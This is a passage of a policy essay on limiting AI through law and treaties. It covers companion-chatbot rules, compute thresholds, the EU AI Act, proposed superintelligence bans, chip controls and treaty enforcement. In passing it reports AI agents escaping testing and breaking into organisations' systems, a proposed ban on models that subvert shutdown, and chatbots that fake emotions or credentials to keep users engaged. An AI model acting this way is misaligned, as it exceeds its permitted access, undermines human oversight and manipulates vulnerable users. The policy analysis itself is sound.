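Other research has found benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, an earlier paper by De Freitas and colleagues, found that a session with one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Both findings can be true if a chatbot comforts people briefly without giving them anyone to see the next day. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty said the app had stopped them from attempting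 suicide. Nobody can check what those students would otherwise have done, but a lawmaker who wants to ban such apps for everyone has to take their reports seriously.

### Reasons for limits, and replies to them

The case for these limits is strongest for children. Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* cites surveys in which many children aged 11 to 16 said chatbots had human-like consciousness and feelings. A child who believes a chatbot will be sad if he logs off is not making the kind of choice that adults claim for themselves.

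Some adults are also vulnerable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Dependence is harder to write into law than age. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's rules for defining vulnerable groups too simply, and want regulators to consider users' mental condition.

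Honesty is a reason for these limits even when no one is harmed. An ordinary chatbot does no computing for a user between messages, so "I missed you all day" is false even if the system has feelings of some kind. An adult may still enjoy the line as fiction, but the objection applies to companies that let users believe it.

In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, argued that developers could soon make a system seem conscious by combining fluent speech, a personality, long memory, apparent goals and claims of experience. He saw no evidence that any existing AI was conscious, but expected many people to believe it anyway and to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He warned that this would divide societies and draw concern away from people and animals. Because engineers would have to build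 such a system deliberately, he thought companies could agree not to build one.

That last step is the weakest. Language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, so a company may have to train the habit out of them rather than just not add it. Suleyman was also asking competitors to adopt the norm voluntarily. In October 2025 Microsoft gave its own assistant, Copilot, an optional animated face called Mico that reacts to what users say. A friendly face is not a claim to be conscious, but each company will be tempted to define the norm so that it permits its own product.

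Another objection is that banning claims of feeling could destroy evidence about AI minds. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, accept that what models say about their feelings is unreliable, because models may only be imitating human writing or saying what the developer wants. They propose training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then testing whether that accuracy extends to questions nobody can check. Training a model either to deny all feelings or to claim them would spoil this test.

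A law could avoid most of this damage by limiting what a product tells customers while letting researchers question a version without the restriction. But training one model for everyone costs less. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) suggests a more even-handed rule that a system should arouse neither more nor less concern than its real moral status deserves. While experts disagree about that status, a chatbot could tell anyone who asks that its moral status is unknown.

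### The rules and their penalties

辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts American and Chinese rules on users' relationships with AI. The American laws of 2025 left the relationship to the user and intervened mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China set out to regulate the relationship itself. New York has since moved towards the Chinese approach for minors.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Penalties |
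|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services | Published 10 April 2026, in force since 15 July | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; no inducing emotional dependence; reminders after two hours of continuous use | Suspension or closure; fines up to about $30,000 |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; publish a plan for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
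| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | Disclose at the start and every three hours; have a plan for suicidal users | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York's 2026 law on minors | Signed 28 October 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 | Withhold twelve kinds of feature from minors and users of unverified age | Up to $25,000 per violation; possible shutdown |
| Federal GUARD Act | A bill, passed by a Senate committee | No companion chatbots for minors; check users' ages | Criminal fines up to $250,000 per offence |

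China's measures cover services that simulate a person's character and style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and education unless those involve such interaction. A provider must not design its service to replace real social contact. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has submitted the assessment.

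The main threat to a large company is an order to close, because a $30,000 fine is too small to matter. EFE's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA* (2026) reports that, days before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the customised agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. Users wrote that they were heartbroken. Many of the agents were tools that the rules did not cover. A law professor quoted by 冯 (2026) in *拟人化互动服务之变*, a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, explains that the companies couldn't check every agent their users had built, so they closed the whole feature to be safe.

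Smaller companies responded unevenly. One companion app disappeared from app stores, and another suspended its service to make changes. A third added identity checks, but when the newspaper's reporters tried it again after 15 July, they still found sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. The national regulator then opened a four-month campaign that covers such characters, according to *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026).

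New York's first law covers disclosure and crises. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. With penalties of $15,000 a day, a year of violations would cost about $5.5 million, enough to ruin a small app but not OpenAI.

New York's new law regulates chatbot design, barring a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" (quoted in Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). It also covers flattery, romantic relationships, unprompted emotional questions and encouragement to keep secrets from adults. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the sponsor's memo described chatbots that act sad when a child tries to leave. He also points out that the law can apply to general-purpose assistants,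 and that every user gets the child's version until the company verifies that they are an adult.

In September 2026, California enacted a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions nationwide for everyone under 18, which would keep a careful company from losing young users to a rival in another state. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that before the vote, senators limited the bill's age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. Some supporters worried about what companies would do with the identity documents they collected. No floor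 vote had been scheduled at that point, and in late October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

Much American enforcement has so far relied on older laws. For example, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

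### Can outsiders enforce a limit on personality?

Regulators, journalists and competitors can check a chatbot's personality by opening an account and talking to it, whereas a company can hide how fast it is training its next model. In November 2026, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that characters on Talkie had sent sexual and abusive messages to children. Singh reports that Apple removed the app from its store worldwide within days. Apple didn't need a court ruling to do this, and the removal could cost MiniMax far more than any of the fines in the table.

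Tests of this kind can miss how a chatbot with a long memory behaves after months with a lonely user, which may differ from how it behaves in a reporter's first hour. Age checks can also fail when users state their own age, as Talkie let them do. Stronger checks catch more children but require adults to give up some privacy.

Vague wording is a larger problem. An analyst quoted by Boston 25 News asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that says "I'm sorry to hear that", as a polite shop assistant would, might be claiming to have emotions. The professor quoted by 冯 complains that China's rules set no measurable threshold for inducing addiction. When rules are unclear, companies that fear a shutdown may remove harmless features, as ByteDance and Alibaba did, while those that expect only a small fine may risk a violation. Tech:NYC, an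 industry group, warns that companies could cut minors off from tutoring and homework tools, and it thinks New York's wording may violate the right to free speech.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by banning specific behaviour. Investigators can count how often a chatbot claims to be human, professes love to a test account registered to a 13-year-old, or pleads with a user who has said goodbye, but they have no comparable way to measure excessive warmth.

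Voluntary limits are easier to write than legal ones, but also easier to undo. Character.AI had restricted chats for minors before it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions, because no law compelled them. A buyer would have a financial reason to do so, since the value of the business depends partly on how long people stay.

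Another gap is that one country's rules may not cover providers or users in other countries. China's measures protect only the public inside China, and Latham & Watkins think they are unlikely to apply to foreign providers. MiniMax therefore had to change its Xingye app in China, while its Talkie app went on serving children elsewhere. App stores can close part of this gap because Apple and Google control which apps most phones can install, but they set their own standards and often act only after bad publicity.

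Regulators have much less control over downloadable models. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model, give it a loving persona and remove every reminder that it is a machine, and there is no operator to fine. Most people won't go to that trouble, so a company that obeys the law would probably lose few customers to open models. A limit on companion products can therefore work even if some people evade it, because each of them gains a private companion and no power over anyone else.

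## Legal limits on what AI systems may be able to do

Capability restrictions are legal limits on building or releasing AI systems above a set level or with a set ability, such as breaking into banks or building their own successors. These laws can tolerate much less evasion than a law on AI companions, since one system outside the law may be enough to cause a disaster. Lawmakers have to tie the limits to something officials can measure, and every measure misses some of the systems the law is meant to cover.

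### Five things a law can limit

| What the law limits | What officials measure | Who can measure it | How a developer could comply and still reach the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | Arithmetic operations, estimated from the chips and their running time | The developer and the data centre's owner | Use better algorithms, or build on a model that someone else trained |
| Tested abilities | Scores on tasks such as breaking into a practice network | Evaluators with full access to the model | Pass the test, then add tools or more computing time |
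| Methods, such as using AI to improve AI | What staff and AI agents do inside the company | Inspectors or embedded evaluators | Describe the work as safety research or routine programming |
| Release to the public | Whether outsiders can use the model | Anyone | Keep the model and use it in-house |
| Access to chips | The speed and number of chips sold | Sellers and customs officers | Buy chips just below the limit, smuggle them, or rent them abroad |

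Limits on release are the easiest to check, but they do little to slow a race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Tests directly measure the ability that worries lawmakers, but nobody can run them until at least an early version of the model exists, and by then it may be too late for an effective ban. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The model's owner also can't easily prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore prefers to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them.

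### Why lawmakers count compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model) and by the number of word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

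That is just above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. American states use 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds because officials can count compute objectively and step in before a dangerous ability appears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the thresholds also spare small businesses, since only a few companies can afford such large training runs.

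Better algorithms weaken these thresholds. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast one. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but with estimates this far apart it can't know how quickly to lower it. A lower threshold would also catch more companies whose models are harmless.

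Limiting compute might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The effect seems modest. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations behind two open models and found that about half would have been possible under very tight limits, such as a cap of eight advanced chips.

A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer on each problem. The model in the example uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million fragments of reasoning, which is about one fifty-millionth of the European threshold. None of this counts as training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold laws and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computing.

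A company can also avoid a threshold by starting from someone else's model. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute.

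Compute thresholds work better for choosing which developers to inspect than as legal caps, because the leading developers still use enormous amounts of compute and inspectors can then test what their models do. The AI researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted", which is a fair criticism of caps.

### What European and American laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, document its safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains. These duties do not set a maximum level of ability.

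Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion. If a few months' lead over competitors is worth more than that to the company, probably only the threat of losing the EU market would deter it from breaking the rules.

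The first major test concerns two similar failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude model broke into the systems of three organisations after a setup mistake at a testing partner gave it real internet access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. At the time of the report, it had only sent them requests for information.

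Some lawyers think the Act's research exemptions cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. On this reading, the Act applies to a dangerous experiment only after containment has failed, much as liability does. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, under which an escape could show that a company had badly assessed the risks of its internal research.

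Like European product liability rules, the Act binds foreign developers that sell in Europe, but they can keep their strongest models in-house or delay selling them there. A large fine could also provoke the American government, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

American state laws are milder. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish and follow a safety framework, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that rule.

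These state laws make developers' choices easier to see without limiting what their AI systems can do, so a careful company loses little by obeying them. For the same reason, the laws hardly change what a developer gains by racing.

### Banning superintelligence, or AI that builds AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to limit how capable AI systems may become. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules for it.

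Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The threat of prison avoids the judgment-proof problem because it doesn't depend on how much the offender can pay. Congress has not passed the bill. When the sponsors announced it, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its level of support as unclear.

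Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion for a ban on AI far more capable than people. He says that nobody knows how to keep control of such AI, and that a company that waited for a solution could not stop others from going ahead. He thinks a ban is enforceable because advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers. He expects this to change within years as algorithms and chips improve, so he wants the ban now.

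Opponents have a strong argument that the definitions are flawed, since today's models might already count as superintelligent because they outperform most people at many tasks, and no safe test could show that a system was able to disempower humanity. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, and argued that it would criminalise AI already in use. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had conducted such an attack two months before the bill, so Reason's worry that it would cover existing AI is plausible. Supporters could answer that the attack shows why existing models need limits.

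Casar has since called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. It would forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. People could still use current models for other work. The ban would also protect other limits, such as compute thresholds, which automated researchers could make useless by quickly finding better algorithms.

It is hard to define where self-improvement begins. Dario Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would prohibit ordinary programming with these models, but a company could evade a ban on only the extreme case by having one employee approve whatever the models produce.

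In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He instead proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt and that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

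*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

| Measure | Median delay before AI fully automates AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
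| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement has an effect of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The postponement may well lose Anthropic sales, but lost sales are a poor measure of how much it slows the development of dangerous abilities.

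The estimates for a legal wait are based on the generous assumption that it would apply to every small improvement. But Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a company could improve its models in many small steps and never have to wait. The exemption for safety work leaves another gap, because an AI system that helps researchers understand a model may also help them make it more capable.

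Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that a company with a tenth of its research compute would take about six times as long to get through the period of rapid AI progress, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. Amodei prefers to block models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but he has not proposed specific levels.

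Amodei's rule would interfere less with harmless progress if regulators could judge risk well. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concedes that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, but argues that such a system is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. For now, a cap on research compute seems safer, because officials can count chips far more reliably than they can judge whether a new model is under control. They would still have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to run products.

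### Mythos and the codes that protect the internet

Restricting a single ability should be easier than imposing a general limit. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. It gave selected security researchers access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. Defense One (2026) reported in June that the programme had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

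By August, OpenAI and other developers had models with similar abilities, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a few months at most, though that is enough time to repair many systems. The company also gave up less than it would have by pausing development, because it could keep using Mythos itself.

The American government soon began to impose limits of its own. According to Miotti, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a weaker version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. In June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first such request before a launch. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it at first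 limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Cryptography is a harder case. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos helped find better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use. But Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google then told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were progressing faster than expected.

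VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they might with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

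The companies' argument is strong if a rival is likely to find the weaknesses anyway, since early discovery gives everyone time to switch to safer codes. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The argument is much weaker if the rival's best chance is to steal the method from an American company. The government knows more about foreign spying, but it isn't neutral either, because the NSA can use secret weaknesses to read other countries' messages.

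A limit on one ability is also hard to build into a model. A developer can make the model refuse requests to find flaws in a code, but can't easily remove the mathematical skill involved, because that skill has many other uses.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. Secret limits can stop a particular release, but they do little to reduce the pressure to race. A company can't tell whether its rivals face the same limits, so it can't safely slow down and expect them to do the same. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but through a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

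### Chip controls as a limit on a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions differ from a penalty for racing because China didn't agree to them and they apply whether Chinese developers are careful or not.

Suppose export controls lower developer B's payoff by 3 points whatever it does. If A is careful, B now gets 11 points by racing and 7 by being careful, instead of 14 and 10. Racing is still better by 4 points, so the controls leave B worse off without giving it a reason to be careful. They would give it one only if A promised to lift them in return for B being careful, and if they lowered B's payoff by more than 4 points.

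The controls could still slow B down, though the evidence on China suggests a limited effect. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit under the first limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model behind its success in early 2025. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

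In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The export controls have not stopped Chinese developers, but they have not clearly failed either, since nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. US policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

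Chips may matter more if AI systems take over AI research, because a country with fewer chips can then run fewer automated researchers. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten chip controls. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating their inclusion in defence legislation. One bill would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad. Amodei also wants to limit China's remote use of foreign data centres. He may be right about the danger, but his company would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

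Controls can help or hurt later cooperation. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to join a mutual pause but the laggard more reluctant. Controls that widen America's lead could therefore make China less willing to accept a limit.

Export controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Barnett notes that governments can track new AI chips fairly easily while a few factories make nearly all of them, but that tracking would become much harder if production spread. On the other hand, the United States can offer to relax the controls as part of a bargain.

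### When only one country has a limit

A national limit can stop companies in one country from racing one another, but it can also benefit developers in other countries. In the two-developer game, if A's government forces A to be careful while B races, B's payoff rises from 6 to 14 and A's falls from 6 to 4. B then has more to gain from racing, and A's government comes under pressure to repeal the law.

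In the stag hunt the same law has the opposite effect, because B is willing to be careful too once it can see that the law binds A. A unilateral limit is therefore a sensible first move if the rival also fears the race, but it puts the side that adopts it at a disadvantage if the rival doesn't.

A country with a lead can accept some restraint in either game. If the American lead is about seven months, a waiting period that delays the most capable systems by up to five months would use most of it but not all. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers a little, to the extent that they learn from American models. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so a limit that long would have to bind China too.

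## Why some international agreements between rivals last

A limit that bound both China and the United States would need an agreement between them, and no court or police force could make either country keep it. The economist Scott Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that no state has to join a treaty, and that a state that has joined can often break it without being forced to comply. A treaty between rivals therefore has to be self-enforcing, giving each member reasons to stay and to comply.

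### Barrett's three conditions

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty on a shared danger must make states want to join, make members want to comply, and change their behaviour enough to be worth having. Negotiators can easily meet two of these conditions by giving up the third. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and every member complied, because it did not require them to cut emissions.

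The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require cuts from industrialised countries, and Barrett thinks it failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. Russia joined because its limit was far above its emissions. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it, or miss its target again.

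The World Trade Organization does better because the injured country can punish the violator itself. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the organization found broke its rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a crucial state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

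Retaliation of this kind mainly hurts the cheater. If a state broke an AI limit, its rival might be able to retaliate similarly by cutting off the cheater's chip supply. But if the rival could respond only by racing again, the punishment would endanger everyone, so a very frightened rival might not carry it out.

### Why large treaties tend to be shallow

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains why deep agreements with many members are hard to sustain. In a simple version of its model, each country that restrains itself gives up 10 and provides the same benefit to every country, including itself. The table uses invented numbers.

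| Countries | Benefit to each from one country's restraint | Each gets if all join | Each remaining member gets if one leaves | Would the others abandon the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −4 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 20 | 14 | No |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1 | −1.2 | Yes |

With two countries, neither can gain by leaving, because the other would then leave too and both would get 0. With five countries and the same benefit, a country that leaves gets 24 instead of 20. The other four could threaten to abandon the treaty in response, but the threat isn't credible because each would give up 14. All five will stay only if the treaty is worth so little that the other four would have no reason to continue after one left.

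In general, full cooperation holds only if the number of countries is no more than 1 + *c*/*d*, where *c* is the cost of restraint and *d* is the benefit each country gets from one country's restraint. For a treaty among 200 countries, the benefit each member gets from one country's restraint can be no more than about half a per cent of the cost of restraint. Barrett also finds that a strong habit of keeping promises doesn't help, because a state that always keeps its promises can still refuse to join the treaty.

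The United States and China are close to the two-country case, which is encouraging. But if a dozen states could build dangerous AI, the two leaders would probably not scrap a valuable limit because one small state had refused to join, and that state would know it. AI also differs from Barrett's example, in which each country's restraint adds the same amount, because a single reckless outsider might cause a catastrophe that cancelled the benefit of everyone else's care.

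### Trade bans and payments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, demands a great deal of its members, yet nearly every country has joined. One reason is that it bans trade in these chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Once most countries had joined, any country that stayed out stood to lose access to their markets for these goods. Barrett notes that this threat was enough, and members never had to impose the ban.

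Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007, and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries easier limits at first. Barrett thinks payments alone achieve little. In this treaty, they mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts in poorer ones.

The Montreal negotiators were also lucky that substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and that the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. An AI treaty could copy the trade ban by denying advanced chips to non-members, as long as members made nearly all of those chips. But it would be harder to find a substitute that the leading AI companies would be happy to sell instead.

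Studies of larger numbers of treaties also suggest that enforcement matters. In one set of environmental agreements, the more demanding ones tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. A synthesis of 224 studies found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties in other areas more effective.

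### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Arms control adds a difficulty that climate treaties mostly lack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring good enough to catch a cheat may also help the inspecting side to attack. Their argument has six steps:

1. Arming is expensive. Two rivals could agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and save the money, so both should want a deal.
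2. A state will keep the deal only if its rival is likely to catch it cheating. Monitoring has to be better if the state could build the banned weapon quickly or would gain a lot from it.
3. If spies and satellites can't see enough, a state can admit inspectors. With enough of them, it could make cheating almost impossible to hide, so distrust alone can't explain why deals are rare.
4. Inspectors also see other things, such as how to attack a base or how little ammunition it holds. This knowledge would help their own side in a war or an arms race.
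5. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. The inspected state will therefore refuse to open up that far.
6. If catching cheats requires more openness than this, the two sides can't make a deal, although both would be better off with one.

The second step can be written as a formula. Leaving out discounting, cheating does not pay when

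(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which a state that cheats would lose. *G* is how much better off a newly armed state is than one caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. Monitors need at least a 44 per cent chance of exposing the effort if λ is 10 per cent, and at least a 76 per cent chance if λ is 15 per cent. If any openness that gave them more than a 60 per cent chance would also tempt them to attack, the two sides could limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

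Coe and Vaynman also consider weapons that bring a sudden, decisive lead. They conclude that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. A state that immediately saw its rival break the deal would be no worse off than with no deal, because the rival would have armed anyway.

This partly answers Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a limit on superintelligence would be unstable, but only if the side that complied could resume work as quickly as the side that cheated. A country that had dismantled its data centres under the treaty would start at a disadvantage.

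### The evidence from Iraq

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. The United States could not check from outside whether the programmes had stopped. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and it concealed most of its biological programme for years after the war, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

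Thorough inspections would have endangered Saddam himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

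In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting inspectors' requests would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

This is strong evidence about why Iraq obstructed the inspectors, but weaker evidence that safer inspections would have prevented the war, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998 and some officials wanted him gone whatever weapons he had. Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries. The trade-off therefore matters in very large rivalries, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

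### Seven attempts at restraint

| Agreement | What it limited | How members checked | How long it held | Why it failed, ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, proposed 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work | An international authority would own or inspect it | Never adopted | The Soviet Union rejected the terms |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size, guns and total tonnage of five powers' large warships | Spies and press reports | Until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
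| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Nuclear weapons for all but five members | International inspectors | Still in force | Inspections, alliances and pressure from the great powers |
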